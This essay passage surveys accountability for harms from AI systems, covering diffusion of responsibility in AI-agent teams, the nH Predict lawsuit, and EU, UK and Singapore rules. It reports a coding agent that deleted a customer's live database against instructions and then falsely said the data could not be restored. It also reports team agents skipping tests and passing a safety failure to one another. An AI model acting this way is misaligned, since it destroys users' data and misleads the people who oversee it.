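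Elish accepts that the operators' mistakes contributed to both accidents but objects to accounts that stop there. Elish chose the cases to illustrate the concept, so they do not show how often it happens, and one of them is a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The technicians could not have known it was malfunctioning. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months looking for the cause and had traced it to the manufacturer.

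This fits the experiments by Meier and colleagues, because people blame the party at fault when they can tell which one it is. After the Tempe crash, people could soon watch a video of the driver, Vasquez, looking down, but the NTSB's preliminary report on the software failures took two months. The police chief suggested soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault. Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone, though, because she could have watched the road.

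### Giving one member the job

When several people share a task, each may leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané showed in 1968 that bystanders were slower to help in an emergency when they thought others had also noticed it. Adding a supervisor may therefore help less than hoped. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit missed as much as people working alone when the automation failed to alert them.

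Teams of AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Each patient treated cost $4,000 and each one sent home cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

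A single agent usually sacrificed less safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gaps were about one and five points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they found that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it and sometimes treated the problem as another agent's job.

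Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, and letting it change any part, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and worked more reliably across models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did group chats or having the agents review one another's work.

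On average, the single agent's catch rate was 24 points higher than the ordinary team's. This gap shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. That supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause, although they did not vary these behaviours experimentally. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models.

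All the team members were AI agents running on Anthropic's models, so the experiment does not show how people would behave in a mixed team. It does help separate two meanings of responsibility, facing penalties for failure and having a specific job. The safety lead had no salary or licence to lose, and nobody threatened to punish it. It did better because it had a specific job and the authority to do it. If people respond in the same way, some of the benefit we credit to accountability may come from making someone's role clear before anything goes wrong.

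### When a channel changes what people do

Kiener may be right that many people are answerable after a harm, but the sepsis experiment suggests that telling everyone beforehand that they are responsible is a poor way to prevent one. A channel is more likely to improve supervision if a particular person knows that she will have to explain her decisions and can make different ones. Her reason to be careful depends on

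cost of being blamed × (chance of blame if careless − chance of blame if careful)

A nurse who cannot change the dose that software sets is as likely to be penalized when she is careful as when she is careless, so threatening her with a heavier penalty gives her no more reason to be careful. It may give her a reason to hide mistakes. The same is true of an operator who is blamed for every failure, including those nobody in her position could have prevented.

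What the supervisor has to explain also matters. If the employer of the developer who approves 200 requests a day asks questions only after something goes wrong, she will have to explain herself at most about once a week. If a reviewer instead picks five of her approvals at random each day and asks why she allowed them, she will have to explain 25 in a working week, nearly all of them for harmless requests. She cannot prepare by guessing which answer the reviewer wants, because the right decision was sometimes to approve and sometimes to refuse.

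This arrangement follows from Tetlock's results and the experiments with students, but none of the studies described here has tested it on people who supervise current AI agents. It could fail if the developer learned to write plausible reasons for approving requests she had barely read. Reviewers could reduce that risk by planting a few faulty requests that no one could honestly justify approving.

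Parks's accountability channel can be worth having even if it fails this test. A hospital that agrees to answer for its software owes an injured patient an explanation and compensation, even if the agreement never made a doctor more attentive. But a bank gains neither benefit if its loan officer, like the powerless accountability officer, is only there to take the blame, as she would be if she were responsible for 500 automated decisions an hour with no time to read them and no access to the system's records.

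## What a working channel of accountability requires in practice and law

Even a loan officer with time to think and full access to the system's records is no help to a refused applicant who doesn't know the officer exists. A channel of accountability has to work for people on the outside, who may know only that something has gone wrong. It needs five parts:

1. a named party who has to answer;
2. records from which someone can reconstruct the decision;
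3. an explanation that the people affected can understand and use;
4. power to change or stop the system;
5. redress, such as money, an apology or restored care.

The records have to come from a source other than the AI system's own account of its actions. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a coding agent from the company Replit that wiped a customer's live database after he had told it not to touch the data. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he later did so by hand. Medsker and Virmani want systems to log each action as it happens and, because an agent can ignore instructions, they also want the software to limit what it can do, for example by removing permissions.

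Accountability can work when the case is simple. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and awarded him C$812. Moffatt had one company to complain about, one false statement to prove, and a tribunal that could hear his case. Medsker and Virmani point out that these conditions rarely occur together.

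### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023, patients sued the US health insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar past patients. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

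The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict decided when coverage ended, and that employees had to follow it or risk losing their jobs. UnitedHealth says that physicians made the decisions. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports the company's position that the tool was only a clinical guide. No court has decided who is right, and the two sides had not formally agreed on any facts when their lawyers filed the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025).

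The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and Potter says only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If both figures are right, of every 10,000 patients denied care, 20 appealed and 18 won. Nobody tested the other 9,980 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower.

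**Who had to answer.** The insurance contract said only that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions. Besides the companies, the lawsuit names "Does 1–50", placeholders for people the plaintiffs could not identify. UnitedHealth argues that the plaintiffs have sued the wrong party. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to identify the people who developed and approved nH Predict and the members of its internal AI Review Board (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth objected that naming everyone involved in ending patients' coverage would mean naming thousands of current and former employees. The court ruled that naming only those who handled the plaintiffs' own cases was not enough.

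**Records and explanation.** The same order requires UnitedHealth to disclose policies and training materials back to 2017, documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and the AI Review Board's papers on it. UnitedHealth may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code and the medical guidelines behind it, because the court did not consider them relevant to a breach of contract. That is reasonable if the question is whether a doctor or an algorithm made the decision, but Lokken's family could not use the remaining documents to work out why the tool produced its estimate for him.

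A working channel of accountability needs the power to change the decision. Patients whom UnitedHealth denied could appeal to an independent reviewer, ask the same reviewer to reconsider, then go before an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that came close to the final stage so that none could reach a court. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge let the plaintiffs sue without finishing the appeals. He assumed that their allegations were true, as judges do at that stage of a lawsuit, but did not rule on whether they were.

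Even a successful appeal changed only one decision and left the tool as it was. Staff may not have had much more power. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's prediction. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, and each patient's predicted stay was 20 days, the coordinator could add a total of one day for every five patients. The court also cited a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but other policies may have changed at the same time, which is one reason the court wanted records from before 2019.

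Killoran and Park argue that institutions should treat public blame as information about what has failed. For example, the complaint "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that a system has taken authority away from people. By the same reasoning, a company that loses nine appeals in ten should investigate its decisions without waiting for a lawsuit.

**Redress.** The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving two based on the insurance contract. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes two possible measures of damages: compensation for the alleged breaches, or the extra premium that customers supposedly paid for a human review they did not get. The second is probably easier to calculate for a large group, but it would be the same whether or not a customer lost any care.

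On 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking to proceed as a class action, with the case expected to be ready for trial in about December 2027. But at the September hearing, the court extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others, so these dates may be postponed (*Minute Entry* (2026)). In July, lawyers had asked to replace William Hull, a plaintiff who had died, with the executors of his estate (*Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026)).

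### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act has rules on all five parts for systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Part of the channel | Rule for high-risk systems | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable party | Providers give their name and address; deployers tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them | Neither has to name a person who will answer |
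| Records | Systems log events automatically, and providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Authorities can demand the logs, but the Act gives affected people no general right to them |
| Explanation | People can ask the deployer what part the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were | The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects |
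| Power to intervene | Deployers assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and the system must let them override or stop it | The power is useless if they do not notice the problem |
| Redress | Anyone can complain to the authority that supervises the market | The Act itself provides no compensation |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. Lokken was injured in 2022, and the court did not order UnitedHealth to produce its records until 2026. A deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them long before such an order, unless another law required it to keep them.

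Compensation has to come from other laws. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court will be able to presume that its product was defective. The directive covers injury and damage to property, so it would not help someone who was wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm.

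Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the duties were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans are due to come into force on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

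European data-protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid this obligation by having an employee sign off on each decision. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025, the court added that people must receive an intelligible account of how the system actually used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If a European insurer said that its staff made the decisions, a court could therefore ask how heavily they relied on the algorithm.

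### Where Parks misreads the Act

Parks cites the AI Act as a sign that regulators are moving towards his view of accountability. He is right about the direction but wrong about several of the rules.

Parks uses self-driving cars to illustrate the Act's logging and assessment duties, but those duties do not apply directly to vehicles, which the Act leaves mainly to the EU's separate approval rules. The Commission is only required to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing future vehicle rules. EU vehicle law does require event data recorders, but it makes their data available to national authorities for accident research, which is much less access than Parks wants for victims.

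Only some deployers of high-risk AI must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment, and they must do so before first using the system, not "before market entry" as Parks says. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The bank with the loan panel would have to carry out an assessment, but a company that makes companion robots would not have to do so merely because it sells them. This weakens the parallel with Parks's own Care-Impact Assessment, which developers would carry out before release.

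A European counterpart of nH Predict would be a borderline case for high-risk classification under the EU AI Act. Estimating how long someone needs care is different from pricing insurance, but the Act also classes as high-risk some systems that decide on public healthcare benefits for a public authority. A private insurer running a public scheme could fall under that rule. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

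Parks's third mistake is to say that the Act lists emotion recognition systems as high-risk when schools or employers use them. The Act has generally prohibited these uses since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion recognition elsewhere is generally high-risk, as he says later in the paper. A companion robot that infers sadness from an old man's voice or face would therefore probably count as high-risk. One that infers it only from his words would not count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition requires biometric data.

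These corrections do not affect his moral argument, but they mean he cannot use the Act to show that the law already provides an accountability channel for self-driving cars, one of his two main examples.

### Putting a company in the driver's place

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car signals this person to take over, it must allow enough time, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

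Under the Act, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed this requirement, and Vasquez would have remained legally responsible as its driver. The Act therefore doesn't protect people who supervise unfinished systems, but it prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving while relying on the owner to catch its mistakes.

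The other parts of the channel are also stronger than in the AI Act. The authorised company must share safety information, and withholding it can be a crime. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame. The government can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured cyclist does not have to prove that the software was defective. The full scheme is not yet in force, but the government has said it aims to implement it in the second half of 2027.

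### A Florida jury divides the fault

When a driver using an assistance system is still supposed to watch the road, courts have to divide the fault for a crash. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

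In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Unlike the prosecutors in the Tempe case, the jury could hold both the driver and the company responsible. McGee admitted he had not been paying attention, but this did not excuse Tesla for Autopilot's design or warnings. The two shares of responsibility add up to 100 percent, as Tibebu and Shemtaga's completeness axiom requires, and the jury did not have to cap either party's share at the probability that party had assigned to the crash. But Florida generally does not apply joint and several liability, so each party pays only its own share. If McGee had been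 unable to pay his $86 million, the plaintiffs could not have collected it from Tesla.

The case also shows how much accountability depends on records. According to *The Washington Post*, Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not deliberately hidden the data. Few injured people could afford such an expert.

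### Whether a company can be the one who answers

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. The framework advises them to limit what an agent can do, allocate responsibilities among the people involved, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight works. This would help a company decide who inside it should answer for an agent, but it gives people outside the company who are harmed no new right to find out who that person is or to demand a reply.

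The British law makes a company answerable, whereas Singapore's guidance also calls for responsible people inside the organisation. Parks wants both, but doesn't settle how to combine them. He allows an "institution" to be the answerable party, yet objects that no Uber executive could apologise in person for Herzberg's death.

A company can provide most of the channel better than any one employee can. It owns the records, can switch the system off and usually has more money. It also remains answerable when staff leave, which matters in a case like the one over nH Predict, which involves thousands of current and former employees. Making one of them answer alone would create another moral crumple zone.

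But a company can explain or apologise only through someone who speaks for it. Air Canada could satisfy the tribunal by paying C$812, and for an airfare that was probably enough. Lokken's family might reasonably want someone to tell them why his coverage ended, and a payment from an unnamed department would not do that. The company should therefore have the duty to answer, and should give each complainant the name of a person with the authority to obtain the records, pause the system and offer redress. When that person leaves, the company must appoint a replacement.

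This arrangement fails if the company disappears, as with the paralysed man whose speech device outlasted its maker. Compulsory insurance could pay him if the device injured him, but an insurer could not explain a fault or repair it. Regulators could require makers of such devices to deposit their software and technical records with a third party in advance, so that another company could take over the work.
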